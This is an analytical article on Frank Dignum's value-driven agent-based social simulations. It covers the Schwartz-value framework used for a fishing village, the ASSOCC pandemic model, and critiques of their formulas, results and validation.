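# Frank Dignum on value-driven agents and human motivation in social simulation

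## Why Dignum gives simulated people values

Frank Dignum is a Dutch computer scientist who builds computer models of societies. The simulated people in his models choose what to do based on human values and needs, rather than by calculating which action would gain them the most. According to Umeå University's *Real AI is Social AI* (2020), Dignum was born in Amsterdam in 1961, took his doctorate at the Free University there in 1989, set up the computer science department of the University of Swaziland, and taught in Lisbon before returning to the Netherlands. He then worked at Utrecht University, and since 2019 he has held a chair in socially aware artificial intelligence at Umeå University in northern Sweden. On his staff page, he describes his group's work as modelling norms, values, practices and conventions to make social simulations "more realistic" and give insight into how a society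 will react to a new policy or a natural disaster.

### Simulated societies and the rational agent

Dignum works in agent-based social simulation. Modellers in this field write programs in which many simulated people, or agents, live in a small world with homes, workplaces and shops. The program runs in time steps, or ticks. At each tick, every agent assesses its situation and chooses an action, which changes the situation of other agents, for example by infecting them or leaving fewer fish for them to catch. Overall patterns, such as an epidemic wave or an emptying village, result from thousands of these choices; the modeller does not program them directly. The modeller can then change one thing, such as whether the schools are open, and run the program again to compare the results.

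Many models of society do without such agents. Epidemiologists usually divide a population into compartments (susceptible, exposed, infected, recovered) and move people from one to the next at set probabilities. Dignum, Davidsson and colleagues (2020), in *Analysing the combined health, social and economic impacts of the corovanvirus pandemic*, object that people in such a model are "passive containers of the virus". The model represents a school closure as a lower chance of transmission. But parents may respond by leaving their children with grandparents, or by taking turns to look after each other's children at home, and the virus may then have more places to spread. An epidemiologist can adjust the probability to allow for this, but the model still doesn't represent the childcare arrangements, so nobody can use it to see what went wrong or try out a remedy.

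An agent-based model can include the grandparents, provided that the modeller can write a rule for how people choose. Economics offers one in *homo economicus*, the agent who always chooses the greatest utility or profit. TU Delft's *Modelling Social Agents for Policy-Makers* describes this kind of rationality as holding consistent beliefs and preferences over outcomes, and using them to optimise one's actions. The rule is attractive because it covers every situation and the modeller needs only the payoffs. A fisher who follows it goes to sea when the catch will fetch more than the trip costs, and sells the boat when the money would earn more elsewhere. Dignum and his co-authors grant that economic models explain and predict some behaviour very well. But they object that people also act for other reasons, and they point to laboratory games in which players turn down free money because the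 split seems unfair.

Other modellers share Dignum's complaint about the rational agent but not his remedy. Wijermans and colleagues (2020) reviewed the literature on fishers' behaviour and want fishery models to account for human diversity. *Modelling Adaptive and Anticipatory Human Decision-Making in Complex Human-Environment Systems* also does without *Homo economicus*. Its simulated fishers learn, compare themselves with others and are satisfied once their income reaches a threshold. None of this requires a theory of values, so the failings of the rational agent are not in themselves an argument for Dignum's alternative, which starts from psychology.

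### Ten values and four motives

A value, in the sense of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, is a lasting and abstract idea of what matters in life. His theory has ten: universalism (concern for all people and for nature), self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, tradition, conformity and benevolence. Everyone holds all ten, but people prioritise them differently. Heidari, Jensen and Dignum build their framework in *Simulations with Values* (2018) on this point. They compare the head of a multinational company with an employee of a non-profit organisation. The employee does more that serves universalism and the executive more that serves power, but the employee still sometimes does something for power.

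The order of the list matters because Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, so benevolence, the last, sits next to universalism, the first. Neighbouring values are compatible. Tradition and conformity, for example, both require self-restraint, so a person who pursues one usually serves the other as well. Values become less compatible the farther apart they are, and those on opposite sides conflict, as power does with universalism and achievement with benevolence. *No Pizza for You* (2017), by Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues including Dignum, gives the example of an employer who pays low wages, which is good for his own wealth but bad for his employees'. The two values conflict, but neither rules the other out. The employer has to balance them according to his priorities, because nobody would profit if he raised wages until the company went bankrupt.

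This theory is convenient for someone writing a simulation because ten numbers describe a person's priorities, and the circle limits which combinations are plausible. Dignum's 2019 lecture slides, *Social Simulations and Social Reality*, show two agents in the same village. The universalist wonders how much to donate to the public good, while the power-oriented one wonders whether fishery or a bigger house is the better investment.

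Values are inconveniently abstract. Valuing tradition doesn't determine whether an agent goes fishing on a given morning, and one action can serve several values. Heidari and colleagues observe that people in a fishing village might fish to be close to nature (universalism), for the adventure (stimulation), for money and standing (power), or because their family has always done it (tradition and conformity).

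Dignum's account of behaviour also includes four motives that he and his colleagues take from the psychologist David McClelland. These are basic drives that all people share and that are always active. Achievement is the wish to move from the present situation to one the person considers better. Affiliation is the wish for company. Someone may visit his grandparents to ask a question he could have texted, just because he wants a chat. Power is the wish to be autonomous and to manage tasks without help, which is different from what the word means in Schwartz's list. Avoidance keeps people away from situations in which they do not know how to behave or what to expect of others.

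The setting also determines which actions are open to a person and which come to mind. People in a bar often drink alcohol, though they don't have to. In *Social AI is under-explored and essential*, a profile by the Swedish research programme WASP, Dignum says, "Most of our behaviour is based on social context".

### The argument for explicit motives

Dignum gives simulated people values because real people weigh several things at once, even within one choice. An agent that simply sleeps when it is tired takes less computation to run and is easier to understand, but Dignum shows such an agent in his slides with "not that simple" written over it. Cranefield and colleagues imagine a person who is trying to lose weight but eats cake on his birthday. He looks inconsistent only to an observer who assumes he has a single goal. He is balancing enjoyment against health, and health can still affect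 another decision, such as walking to the shop for the cake instead of driving.

A defender of *homo economicus* could put enjoyment, fairness and company into the utility function and let the agent maximise that. Dignum and his co-authors concede that a modeller can do something like this, but they argue that economic theory does not specify how much fairness is worth, which depends on the context and on what happened before. That seems right, though it narrows the dispute considerably. A utility function that changed with the agent's recent history could produce much the same behaviour as a set of values. And although Schwartz's theory lists the values, the modeller still has to choose or measure how much each one matters.

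The clearest argument for explicit motives comes from Jensen (2025), in *Dynamic Context-Sensitive Deliberation for Social Simulations*, a doctoral thesis that Dignum supervised. Jensen imagines a model of a national lockdown. In the first version, all the agents always stay at home, so nobody meets and the virus stops spreading, which hardly ever happened in real lockdowns. In the second version, each agent has a 10% probability of breaking the rule and going out, either to buy groceries or to see friends. The infection curve then flattens during the lockdown and may rise again afterwards, which is much closer to what happened in reality.

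Suppose, though, that a government wants to know whether delivering food to people's homes would keep more of them indoors. The second version can't be used to test this, because its agents go out based on a random number and would go out just as often if food were delivered. If they went out because they lacked food or company, the modeller could supply the food and count how many still went out.

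This argument is persuasive, but it also applies to the models built by Dignum's group. If a random rule can reproduce an infection curve, a good match with that curve does not prove that richer agents have the right motives either. The example also does not favour Schwartz in particular. Agents with only hunger and loneliness could answer the question about food deliveries, as long as the modeller had judged the strength of each correctly.

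Values are especially useful because they stay relatively stable over people's lives, as Cranefield and colleagues report from the psychological literature, and because the same value applies in very different situations. A fisher who puts tradition first may keep the family boat through bad years, turn up at village events and go on taking fish from a shrinking stock. The same priorities then shape behaviour that economists, sociologists and ecologists usually model separately. *Value based Agents for Social Simulation of Fishery Management* (2017), from Dignum's group, argues that exploring the effects of a new fishing policy requires combining social, economic and ecological models, and that the agents' values are the way to join them.

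Dignum and his co-authors make a similar argument about the pandemic. Epidemiologists, economists and network analysts all make assumptions about how people behave, but none of them models that behaviour. When simulated people have to weigh the risk of infection against a day's wages and an evening with the family, the simulation can show how a government rule's effects in one domain spread to the others.

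Stability matters for norms as well. In *Agents with Social Norms and Values*, another thesis Dignum supervised, Heidari (2022) argues that simulated norms without underlying values shift whenever their surroundings change. She calls these mere behavioural patterns, because a real social norm persists through many such changes.

### How much Dignum claims

The 2017 fishery paper makes the strongest claims about realism. It aims for "a more realistic fishery community" and calls a value-based approach "essential". The 2020 COVID-19 paper is more cautious. Its model, ASSOCC (Agent-based Social Simulation of the Coronavirus Crisis), "explicitly avoids providing detailed predictions". Dignum and his co-authors present it as a way to compare policies and show the hard choices between them, and they stress that it should not replace epidemiological or economic models.

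Jensen calls realism a complicated topic and ties it to the model's purpose. For testing policies, he asks for many aspects of daily life, decisions in which those aspects affect one another, and enough agents. This is realism in what a model includes rather than in how accurately it forecasts, and a model can include a great deal and still forecast badly.

Dignum, Heidari and Jensen also write that "not all behavior is primarily value driven". Values usually play an explicit part only in large decisions, such as moving house, changing jobs or adopting a more sustainable way of life, while goals and norms govern everyday behavior. They defend their framework by arguing that many social simulations are about exactly those large decisions. Values can still influence everyday behavior indirectly, since people often choose goals and norms that fit their values, and Dignum's slides treat norms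 as a shortcut that spares an agent from reasoning about values every time.

Even so, the limit fits poorly with a pandemic model, in which most choices are small ones, like whether to go to the shop this afternoon. For ASSOCC, the group merged selected values and motives into a handful of needs, mainly to keep the program fast. This also made the agents follow Schwartz's circle less closely.

The 2018 framework had several forerunners. In *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions*, van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues noted that two agents may share a value but disagree about what constitutes it. Van der Weide addressed this in his 2011 doctoral work with the value tree, a diagram that breaks an abstract value down into more concrete ones until an agent can use them to compare actions. In 2012 Di Tosto and Dignum gave agents drives, which stood for internal needs, and values, which ranked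 those needs, and applied the model to smoking in public places. Dechesne, Di Tosto and colleagues (2013), in *No smoking here*, then used two simulations to study how a society's values affect whether people accept and obey a smoking ban; their agents differed in whether they put legal, social or private norms first. *No Pizza for You* describes a care robot that uses values to pick a meal for an elderly user. Toast is cheap and sustainable but unhealthy, a frozen meal is the healthiest choice, and pizza is what the user wants. Each value has a target and a current level that decays over time, and the robot gives a value more weight when it is far below its target and closely related to the current goal. Heidari and colleagues adopted van der Weide's tree and added the compatibilities and conflicts of Schwartz's circle, which van der Weide's model lacked.

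## How values and needs become actions

An agent in the 2018 framework by Heidari and colleagues works out which of its values most needs attention, then looks for an action that serves that value. It identifies the value using only arithmetic on two numbers for each value, but its search for an action depends on a diagram that the modeller draws by hand.

### How much each value matters

Every value has an importance, τ, between 0 and 100, which represents how often the agent has to satisfy it. The agent ignores a value at 0 and tries to satisfy a value at 100 all the time. If a modeller chose the ten numbers freely, the resulting agents might contradict Schwartz's theory, for example by valuing tradition highly and conformity not at all. To prevent this, Heidari and colleagues impose two conditions based on his circle of values.

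One condition keeps neighbouring values similar. The values have numbers from 1 to 10 in their order around the circle, and the distance between two of them is the number of steps by the shorter way round. Their importances may differ by at most c points per step:

|τ(Vᵢ) − τ(Vⱼ)| ≤ c × (steps between Vᵢ and Vⱼ)

The modeller chooses c, and Heidari and colleagues prefer 20. With c at 20 and tradition at 50, its neighbour conformity must lie between 30 and 70, and benevolence, two steps away, between 10 and 90. Opposite values are five steps apart and may differ by up to 100 points, so this condition doesn't restrict them.

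A separate condition requires the importances of opposite values to add up to between 100 − c/2 and 100 + c/2. With c = 20 the range is 90 to 110, so an agent with universalism at 70 must have its opposite, power, between 20 and 40. If the modeller leaves a value out, its opposite needs an importance above 50, since a weaker one would hardly affect an agent that also has goals and norms to follow. Heidari and colleagues advise dropping this last rule when values alone drive the decisions.

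When the model uses all ten values, they form five such pairs, and the importance an agent gives them always totals between 450 and 550. No agent can therefore care strongly, or weakly, about all ten. This suits a theory about priorities, but it means the model cannot represent an apathetic person.

### Tanks that drain and refill

The other number is the satisfaction level, λ, also between 0 and 100. Heidari and colleagues picture it as the water in a tank, an idea they take from a 2006 simulation of overcrowding by Dörner and colleagues. An agent has one tank per value. Every tank loses 5 points per tick, whatever the value and whoever the agent, and rises when the agent does something that serves the value. The urgency of a value is

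ρ = −((λ − τ)/τ) × 100

This is the percentage by which satisfaction falls short of importance. It is 0 when the two are equal, 100 when satisfaction is zero, and negative when satisfaction exceeds importance.

An action adds (100 − τ) × σ points to the tank, where σ is the weight of the action. Buying a house should affect a person's values more than buying an ice cream, so it gets a larger σ. In the fishing village where Heidari and colleagues tested the framework, choosing a job has a weight of 1. Organising a social event has a weight of 2 because the village allows only one event per eleven residents. Attending an event and deciding whether to donate money to the village council each have a weight of 0.2. Agents make the donation decision every tick but choose jobs only every fourth tick.

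The same action fills the tank of an important value less than that of an unimportant one, so the agent has to return to the important value sooner. This is how the model makes agents act more often on important values.

In an invented example, an agent has τ = 80 and λ = 60 for power, and τ = 50 and λ = 45 for self-direction. The urgency of power is (80 − 60)/80, or 25%, and that of self-direction is (50 − 45)/50, or 10%, so the agent acts on power. An action with σ = 1 adds 100 − 80 = 20 points, which raises λ for power from 60 to 80.

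If both tanks now lose their 5 points, power falls to 75 and self-direction to 40. Their urgencies are 6.25 and 20, so the agent acts on self-direction. An action of the same weight adds 50 points and raises self-direction to 90, far above the level the agent requires. After the next drain, power is more urgent again, at 12.5 against −70. In the long run, the agent needs one such action every 4 ticks to maintain power (20 points gained, 4 × 5 lost) and one every 10 ticks to maintain self-direction.

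The importance of a value has less influence on an agent that is badly deprived. An empty tank has an urgency of 100 whether τ is 20 or 80, so an agent that has been unable to satisfy any of its values no longer prioritizes among them. This may describe desperation fairly well, though Heidari and colleagues do not present it that way.

### From a value to an action

An agent that urgently wants power still needs a way to decide which actions serve it, so the modeller draws one of van der Weide's value trees for each value, with the abstract value at the root and actions at the tips of the branches. When villagers choose a job, universalism branches into unity with nature, social justice and care for the weak, which lead to work as a fisher, a captain or a carer for the elderly. When they decide whether to donate, power (through wealth) and self-direction (through independence) lead to keeping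 the money, while universalism (through equality) and tradition (through the wish to sustain the village) lead to donating. The concrete values inherit the importance of their root, so the modeller doesn't have to set more numbers.

Two agents who care about the environment can have different branches of the same tree. One buys an electric car, while the other thinks the chemicals in the battery do more harm than petrol and takes the bus.

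If only one action is available, the agent takes it. Otherwise it finds its most urgent value and discards every action that is not in that value's tree. If the urgency of two values differs by less than a margin δ, it keeps the actions for both. The agent then uses its goals, norms and motives to choose among the remaining actions, and the modeller decides how many of these filters to include and how they work. A villager whose most urgent value is power might be left with the jobs of captain and mayor, and take the one that better fits a personal goal. The paper gives no rule for when no available action serves the most urgent value.

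An action fills only the tank of the value that motivated it. The job of captain serves both power and universalism, but a villager who takes it for the sake of universalism fills only the universalism tank. This rule fits poorly with Schwartz's theory, in which pursuing one value tends to help its neighbours and hinder its opposite. Heidari and colleagues mention that benevolent actions might also satisfy universalism, but in the formulas a donation made out of universalism neither adds to benevolence nor takes anything from power. Schwartz's circle of values restricts how important each value can be at the start and has no further effect once the simulation is running. From then on, opposite values conflict only as any two values do, by competing for the agent's next action.

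The trees also depend heavily on the modeller's judgement. In the village, being unemployed satisfies tradition and no other value. There may be a good reason, perhaps that the unemployed stay in the village, but Schwartz's theory does not imply this link. Heidari and colleagues criticise earlier researchers for translating abstract values into concrete ones "according to their taste". A value tree improves on this by letting readers see and dispute the modeller's choices, but two careful modellers could still draw different trees and get different simulation results.

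### Errors in the formulas

Heidari and colleagues explain that agents fill the tank with the highest priority first, and ρ rises as a tank empties. But their formula for picking the value uses "arg min", which returns the value with the lowest ρ. If programmed as printed, the agent in the example would attend to self-direction, at 10, and neglect power, at 25. The formula should use "arg max" to select the value with the highest ρ.

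The formal model also contains smaller errors. The test for near-ties checks whether ρ(Vⱼ) − ρ(Vᵢ) is less than δ but omits the absolute-value signs, so a value far less urgent than another also counts as tied with it. The formula for a value's opposite, (5 + i) % 10, works for nine of the ten values but gives 0 for achievement, which is number 5, and no value is numbered 0. The symbol ρ stands both for urgency, which is often negative, and for a threshold between 0 and 100. A programmer would probably correct all of these easily.

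The refill rule is a more serious problem, because correcting it requires a decision about the theory. A value with τ = 100 gains (100 − 100) × σ = 0 points from any action, so the agent can never satisfy the value it is supposed to satisfy constantly. The tank empties within 20 ticks and its urgency stays at the maximum of 100, so the agent keeps trying to satisfy it until its other tanks are empty or nearly so.

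Values a little below 100 have nearly the same problem. With a drain of 5, an action of weight 1 performed every tick can't offset the drain once τ is above 95. For an action of weight 0.2, such as a decision about donating, the limit is 75. A modeller could avoid this by setting a minimum refill or by making important values drain faster instead of fill more slowly, but either change would affect how often agents act on their values.

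The formulas above come from a manuscript on Utrecht University's website, and the version of the framework in the chapter Springer published differs from it. In the chapter, tanks drain by 10 points per tick, and opposite values may add up to anything from 0 to 100. The condition on neighbours is also different. The first five values keep their numbers, and each later value gets 10 minus its number. The importances of two values may differ by at most 10 points for each unit between the resulting numbers.

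This does not reproduce a circle. Self-direction is number 2, and tradition, number 8, also becomes 2, so the two must always be equally important even though they are four steps apart. Hedonism and power must also always be equally important.

The chapter's own tests break this condition. In one test power is at 90 and universalism at 10, and in the other the numbers are reversed, with self-direction and tradition at 50 both times. Universalism and self-direction are neighbours, so they may differ by at most 10 points, but they differ by 40. Power and universalism differ by 80, while the formula allows a difference of at most 50 between any two values. The faster drain adds to the difficulty. When τ = 90, a job chosen for power adds only 10 points to the tank, which loses 40 before the agent next chooses a job.

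The manuscript uses milder settings, with power at 80 and universalism at 30 in one test, and at 20 and 70 in the other. Among the four values in use, these settings only just keep within the limits for neighbours and opposites. Universalism is exactly 20 points from self-direction in both tests, and power and universalism add up to exactly 110 in the first and 90 in the second. Self-direction and tradition narrowly break the remaining rule, which requires them to be above 50 because the village leaves out their opposites, security and stimulation. Both are set at exactly 50. The published chapter therefore shows how a village of extreme agents behaves, while the manuscript's agents come much closer to the priorities that its formulas allow.

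### Five needs for a pandemic

For ASSOCC, Dignum and colleagues kept the draining tanks but replaced the ten values with five needs, chosen for their importance in the pandemic. Some of these needs draw on Schwartz's broader groups of values: conservation (security, tradition and conformity), self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence) and self-enhancement (power and achievement).

| Need | Motive | Values | What satisfies it |
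|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Avoidance | Conservation | Reserves of food and money, a low risk of infection, obeying rules |
| Belonging | Affiliation | Self-transcendence, conservation | Company, acting as the group expects |
| Self-esteem | Power | Self-enhancement | Believing that others accept and follow one's actions |
| Autonomy | Power | Self-direction | Carrying out one's own plans |
| Survival | Avoidance | Conservation | Resting at home when one believes one is ill |

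Dignum and colleagues acknowledge that the mapping is incomplete. They leave out the achievement motive because long-term ambitions, such as getting an education or becoming rich, matter little over a few months of crisis. The tanks are more flexible than in the 2018 framework, since the modeller can adjust the size, threshold and depletion rate for each need. This makes it easier to give agents a plausible daily life, but the modeller also has many more numbers to justify.

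Most of the needs have parts. Safety includes food safety, financial survival, avoidance of risk and compliance with rules, in that order of importance. Dignum and colleagues also mention financial safety, which means having some savings beyond the bare necessities. They take the minimum of food safety and financial survival, and a mean of the rest weighted by importance. The minimum makes sense because having money doesn't make up for a lack of food at home. If an agent's food safety were at 20% and its financial survival at 90%, the average would be a tolerable 55%, while the minimum would be 20%. Dignum and colleagues don't explain how the minimum and the weighted mean combine into one figure for safety.

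Food safety is full when an agent has two weeks of supplies, and only a trip to the shop can raise it. The trip exposes the agent to infection, so it raises one part of safety while lowering another. A very risk-averse agent will put off the trip for longer, but its supplies keep shrinking.

Agents break a lockdown because of their need for autonomy, which they satisfy by following their own plans. A lockdown blocks many of those plans, so the tank that represents this need keeps draining, and when it gets too low an agent may go out despite the rule. Dignum and colleagues use compliance to keep too many agents from doing so. Compliance is the wish to obey, which staying at home satisfies and going out works against. In the preprint of the paper, they describe this wish as a separate need that can fall below zero when an agent breaks a rule. In the published version, they attribute the negative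 value to conformity instead. They place conformity under belonging, and also under survival because copying others is usually safe when one is unsure what to do.

The program separates these ideas more clearly. Jensen lists twelve needs in it, each with a level from 0 to 1: food safety, financial survival, financial stability, sleep, health, risk avoidance, compliance, conformity, belonging, autonomy, leisure and luxury. Self-esteem is no longer included. Compliance now concerns the government's rules, and conformity concerns what an agent's acquaintances do. If the government requires agents to keep their distance from others but an agent's social network ignores the rule, the agent satisfies compliance by keeping its distance and conformity by not doing so.

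Jensen also explains how the agents choose an action. The time of day and the agent's age determine which actions are available. On a weekday morning, for instance, a child can go to school or rest at home but can't go shopping. The agent estimates how each available action would affect every need, adds up the effects, and takes the action with the highest total. Going to the workplace during working hours raises autonomy more than working at home does, and resting at home lowers it. A lockdown changes the effect on compliance to favour working at home. In a run with about 1,000 agents, these calculations took more than half of the computing time.

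This is quite different from the 2018 filter, in which the most urgent value excludes every action that doesn't serve it. In ASSOCC, an action that helps several needs a little can beat one that helps the emptiest need a lot. The change makes the agents better at compromise, but it also brings them closer to the rational agent that Dignum set out to replace. Jensen himself writes that they are "essentially optimising their own need satisfactions". Like *homo economicus*, they give every option a number and take the highest. Their numbers differ from his in counting company and obedience as well as money, and in changing with what the agent has recently done or gone without.

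Other modellers have built agents from needs with less emphasis on Schwartz. In Consumat, a framework by the Dutch researcher Wander Jager, satisfaction determines how hard an agent thinks, whereas in Dignum's models it determines what the agent wants. A contented Consumat agent repeats its last action. A less contented one looks for something similar or, if it is uncertain, imitates others, and a very dissatisfied one compares all its options. Jensen objects that this leaves out norms, and that people with an addiction may be deeply dissatisfied and still repeat the same behaviour. Consumat's successor, HUMAT, is closer to ASSOCC because its agents also weigh all their motives together: experiential needs such as comfort, social needs, and values. Unlike in either of Dignum's models, inner conflict leads HUMAT agents to persuade others or seek advice. Jager, Alonso-Betanzos and colleagues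 (2024), in *Simulating the Role of Norms in Processes of Social Innovation*, used HUMAT to simulate a referendum in Groningen on closing a park road to cars. An agent there may favour the closure because of its values while most of its friends want to keep driving. As Gürcan, Szczepanska and Antosz (2024) explain in *A Guide to Re-Implementing Agent-based Models*, such an agent tries to persuade the most gullible person in its network. If its doubts have nothing to do with other people's opinions, it asks the most persuasive person for advice and may change its own beliefs. The agents in the 2018 model have no comparable way to persuade each other, and a villager torn between power and universalism serves whichever is more urgent.

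## What the simulations of a fishing village and a pandemic showed

### The fishing village

Heidari and colleagues tested their framework on a village with a school, a council, a fish factory, care services and an event hall. A month lasts four ticks, and each run covers about 1,000 ticks, or nearly 21 years. Adults work. Both adults and older villagers can organise or attend events and donate to the council. Free events cost their organisers money, but commercial events earn them some. The council divides its taxes and donations among the school, the care services and the factory.

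In the manuscript, one village is power-oriented (power 80, universalism 30) and the other is universalist (power 20, universalism 70). Self-direction and tradition are 50 in both.

In the universalist village, nearly every job on the boats is filled, and the villagers donate to the council. The boats bring in plenty of fish, so the factory has many vacancies, and workers move back and forth between the factory and a company outside the village. In the power-oriented village, fewer people fish, so the factory has less to process and employs fewer people. As a result, more people work outside the village. The villagers also organise as many commercial events as the village allows.

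Much of this follows from the value trees and the refill rule. Fishing and donating are on the universalism tree, so villagers who often need to satisfy universalism will often fish and donate. With universalism at 70, a donation adds 6 points to the tank and each tick drains 5, so a villager who relied on donations alone would have to donate at five ticks out of six. With universalism at 30, a donation adds 14 points, and donating at roughly one tick in three is enough. The commercial events have a similar explanation. With power at 80, the points from a job only just offset the drain until the next choice of job, whereas organising an event adds 40 at once.

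The loss of factory jobs is more interesting, because no value tree contains it. Factory work serves tradition and outside work serves self-direction. The villagers value these equally in both settings, yet more of them work outside in the power-oriented village. This is because the factory's jobs depend on the supply of fish, while the outside company can take any number of employees. The change in values therefore also affected the jobs of villagers who never wanted to fish.

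Dignum wants simulations to show this kind of link between personal priorities and an economy, but a model could produce it without Schwartz's values. Anything that took people off the boats, such as a fall in the price of fish, would leave the factory short of work, and a villager who cared only about income would also look for a job outside the village. Heidari and colleagues didn't run a village of rational-choice agents for comparison, so their results can't show that values make the village more realistic.

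Heidari and colleagues call the test a validation, meaning that the model reproduces expected relations between variables. They expect, for example, a society with high universalism to be less likely to harm the environment. Yet their universalist village keeps its fishing fleet at full strength, because the tree treats fishing as unity with nature. They don't report what happens to the fish stock, so it is unclear whether the village passes their test.

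A related master's thesis, *Fishery village with values*, put similar agents in an Icelandic village to study overfishing and the migration that follows when the village loses some of its facilities. An advantage of the model was that agents could serve their most important value through their jobs and their other values in their free time. Changing how agents interpreted their values also made some think about the short term and others think further ahead. But the agents had no norms or goals, and they would spend all their money and then be unable to satisfy their values. The tanks track only what an agent lacks now, so the model needs another mechanism to make agents save.

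### Norms without punishment

In a 2022 dissertation, Heidari adds norms to value-driven agents and asks why people keep to a norm when nobody punishes them for breaking it. Governments have to pay to enforce their rules, so a policy that builds on a suitable social norm people already follow may be cheaper and work sooner.

She simulated agents whose environment changed and who faced no sanctions for breaking norms. Norms persisted through the changes and even spread. They changed or disappeared when the agents could no longer do what the norm required or when their value priorities shifted. In a village like the one above, a norm of donating might survive several poor fishing seasons but disappear if everyone ran out of money or if the villagers came to care much more about power.

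The persistence of norms is partly built into the model, because agents that choose according to values the modeller holds constant will tend to keep behaving the same way. Agents that simply repeated their habits would also keep following a norm without punishment. If priorities changed but circumstances did not, only the value-driven agents would have a reason to drop the norm. Heidari's account of how norms end is therefore easier to test against rival explanations than her account of how they last.

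### Closing the schools, twice

The pandemic model, ASSOCC, can be compared more directly with real events. In the preprint of their 2020 paper, Dignum and colleagues used it to study school closures in a town of about 330 agents. The schools closed as soon as one person was infected, and at least one adult in each affected family then worked from home to look after the children. The researchers based their results on 40 runs, each covering two to four months.

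They give infection peaks of about 210 and 215 agents, both around day 10, and 80 and 78 deaths. Their wording doesn't make clear whether they are comparing school closure with no measures or with a policy of working from home. They call the differences "not significant" but still conclude that closing schools "only increases the spreading of the virus", which a difference of five agents can't support.

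Their explanation is at least plausible. Parents and children who have spent the week at home feel a greater need for company, so at the weekend they go to the shops, where they meet people from outside their usual circle. Dignum and colleagues can trace this chain because their agents have explicit needs. However, Dignum and colleagues give two versions of it. In the results, they say closure fails because there are no further restrictions, such as closed restaurants, but in the conclusion they say people go to the shops because other leisure places are closed.

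The simulated epidemic is also unrealistic. After only ten days, nearly two-thirds of the town has the virus at the same time, and about a quarter of the population dies. In 2020, COVID-19 killed roughly one in a hundred infected people or fewer.

The team returned to the question in *Social Simulation for a Crisis* (2021), edited by Dignum, and got the opposite answer. For her chapter, Mijke van den Hurk simulated 1,126 agents in British-style households for 300 days and ran each of four scenarios ten times. The schools now closed when 2% of the population was infected.

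| Scenario | Most agents infected at once | Total infected | Hospital cases | Contacts (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 315 | 752 | 167 | 17 |
| Schools closed | 191 | 650 | 158 | 13 |
| Working from home | 333 | 749 | 163 | 14.5 |
| Both | 167 | 637 | 149 | 11.5 |

Closing the schools lowered the peak by about 40%, but total infections by only 14% and hospital cases by 5%. Working from home slightly raised the peak. Van den Hurk had expected working from home to help and school closure to do little by itself.

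Several things changed between the two studies, including the size of the town, the households and the trigger for closing schools, so it is hard to say what reversed the result. One likely reason is the speed of the epidemic. Van den Hurk halved the contagiousness setting because otherwise almost everyone would catch the virus very quickly and the scenarios could not be compared. The 2020 test had the same problem, since its epidemic peaked before a school closure had much time to work.

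Her result for working from home also depends on the settings she chose. Each type of place has a density factor, which raises or lowers the chance that a contact passes on the virus. She set it to 0.2 for offices and 0.95 for homes, and shops selling non-essential goods also had a high value. Sending people home from the office therefore moves them from a lower-risk place to higher-risk ones. Van den Hurk acknowledges that the factor has to represent both distance and duration, which have opposite effects in an office, where people sit farther apart than in a shop but stay much longer. She also placed 86% of workers in offices to make the effect easier to see, and did not check this figure against employment data.

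A more general finding holds despite these doubts. With both measures in force, contacts fell by about a third but total infections by only 15%, because people met in other places. A policymaker could learn from this to ask where people will go when a building closes. The model is much less reliable for judging whether the closure will do more good than harm.

### Lockdown, wages and prediction

Dignum and colleagues also simulated a lockdown that began with the first infection, much earlier than in real life. Hardly anyone caught the virus. Without government support, money circulated more slowly, but shops selling essentials did well, which the team attributes to hoarding. Other shops avoided bankruptcy only because they could postpone rent and loan payments in the model. Dignum and colleagues write that all of these shops would soon have failed if those costs had been included.

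In a second version, the government paid the wages of people who worked in the closed shops. Total capital then rose slightly because people still had an income but could not spend it on outings or luxuries, and the simulation had no online shopping. The government's reserves fell quickly because it collected less tax and paid out more.

These results show the trade-off clearly, but they come mostly from bookkeeping. Agents with much simpler motives would produce nearly the same accounts as long as they obeyed the lockdown. The agents' needs would matter more in a longer test in which people grew tired of staying home and some broke the rules.

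Dignum and colleagues can answer complaints about unrealistic numbers by pointing to their refusal to make detailed predictions. They say this refusal also prevents politicians from blaming the model for bad advice. According to a news item from Umeå University, the model is likewise meant to show possible scenarios rather than produce more forecasts. About a year into the pandemic, however, Dignum made a much stronger claim in another item from the university, saying that "the models predict the best measures and which ones to avoid, every time".

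The reversal on school closures contradicts that claim and is a problem for the modest version too. A tool for comparing policies has to get the direction of the main differences right, or at least show which assumptions determine it, even if it gets the number of deaths wrong, and the 2020 test did neither.

### Comparison with the Oxford model

In another chapter of the 2021 book, Lorig, Jensen and colleagues tried to validate ASSOCC. Little was yet known about the effects of interventions, so they compared ASSOCC with a simulation that researchers at Oxford had built to study contact-tracing apps. The Oxford model has a million simulated people, who meet through fixed networks at home, at work and at random. It takes the number of meetings from a survey and assumes that 2% of people break quarantine each day.

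Before the comparison, the team replaced ASSOCC's disease model with one based on Oxford's, which seems to have fixed the excessive mortality. The table of probabilities swaps the labels for survival and death in hospital, so it gives a child in hospital a 98.6% chance of dying. With the labels corrected, about 4% of infected elderly agents and 0.2% of infected workers would die.

Both simulations then included a 35-day lockdown and an app that slightly more than half the population used. In each, infections rose, slowed during the lockdown and rose sharply again afterwards. Lorig and colleagues conclude that the two models behave similarly, with "smaller differences", but one of these is the effect of the app, the policy they were testing. In the Oxford model, the app cut the share of people who caught the virus from 62% to 23%. In ASSOCC, about 75% caught it without the app, and only slightly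 fewer with it. A health minister deciding whether to pay for an app would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which model they used.

Lorig and colleagues suggest that ASSOCC's higher number of contacts is one reason. Its agents have about 60 a day, because everyone in the same place counts as a contact. In the Oxford model, adults have about 11 a day outside the household, based on whom people in the survey remembered meeting. The team argues that people don't remember everyone on the bus, though any of them could pass on the virus. That is fair, but it doesn't show that 60 is right. Even during the lockdown, ASSOCC's agents had about 10 contacts a day, roughly as many as the Oxford model's adults had outside the household in normal times.

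Agreement between the models would have been weak evidence of realism anyway, especially after one had borrowed the other's disease model. Lorig and colleagues describe a difference in behaviour that is more useful. ASSOCC's agents break quarantine mostly at weekends, when they have no work and their need for company is more urgent, whereas in the Oxford model the rate is the same every day. The weekend pattern comes from the agents' needs and weekly routine, and researchers could check it against records of people's movements.

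### Faster agents with similar behaviour

ASSOCC's agents were also too slow for large simulations. Jensen measured 222 seconds of deliberation in a run with 1,004 agents and 7,881 seconds in a run with 10,028. Ten times as many agents took 35 times as long, partly because the program kept recounting who was where. Jensen removed this inefficiency to make his comparison fair, then changed how the agents decide.

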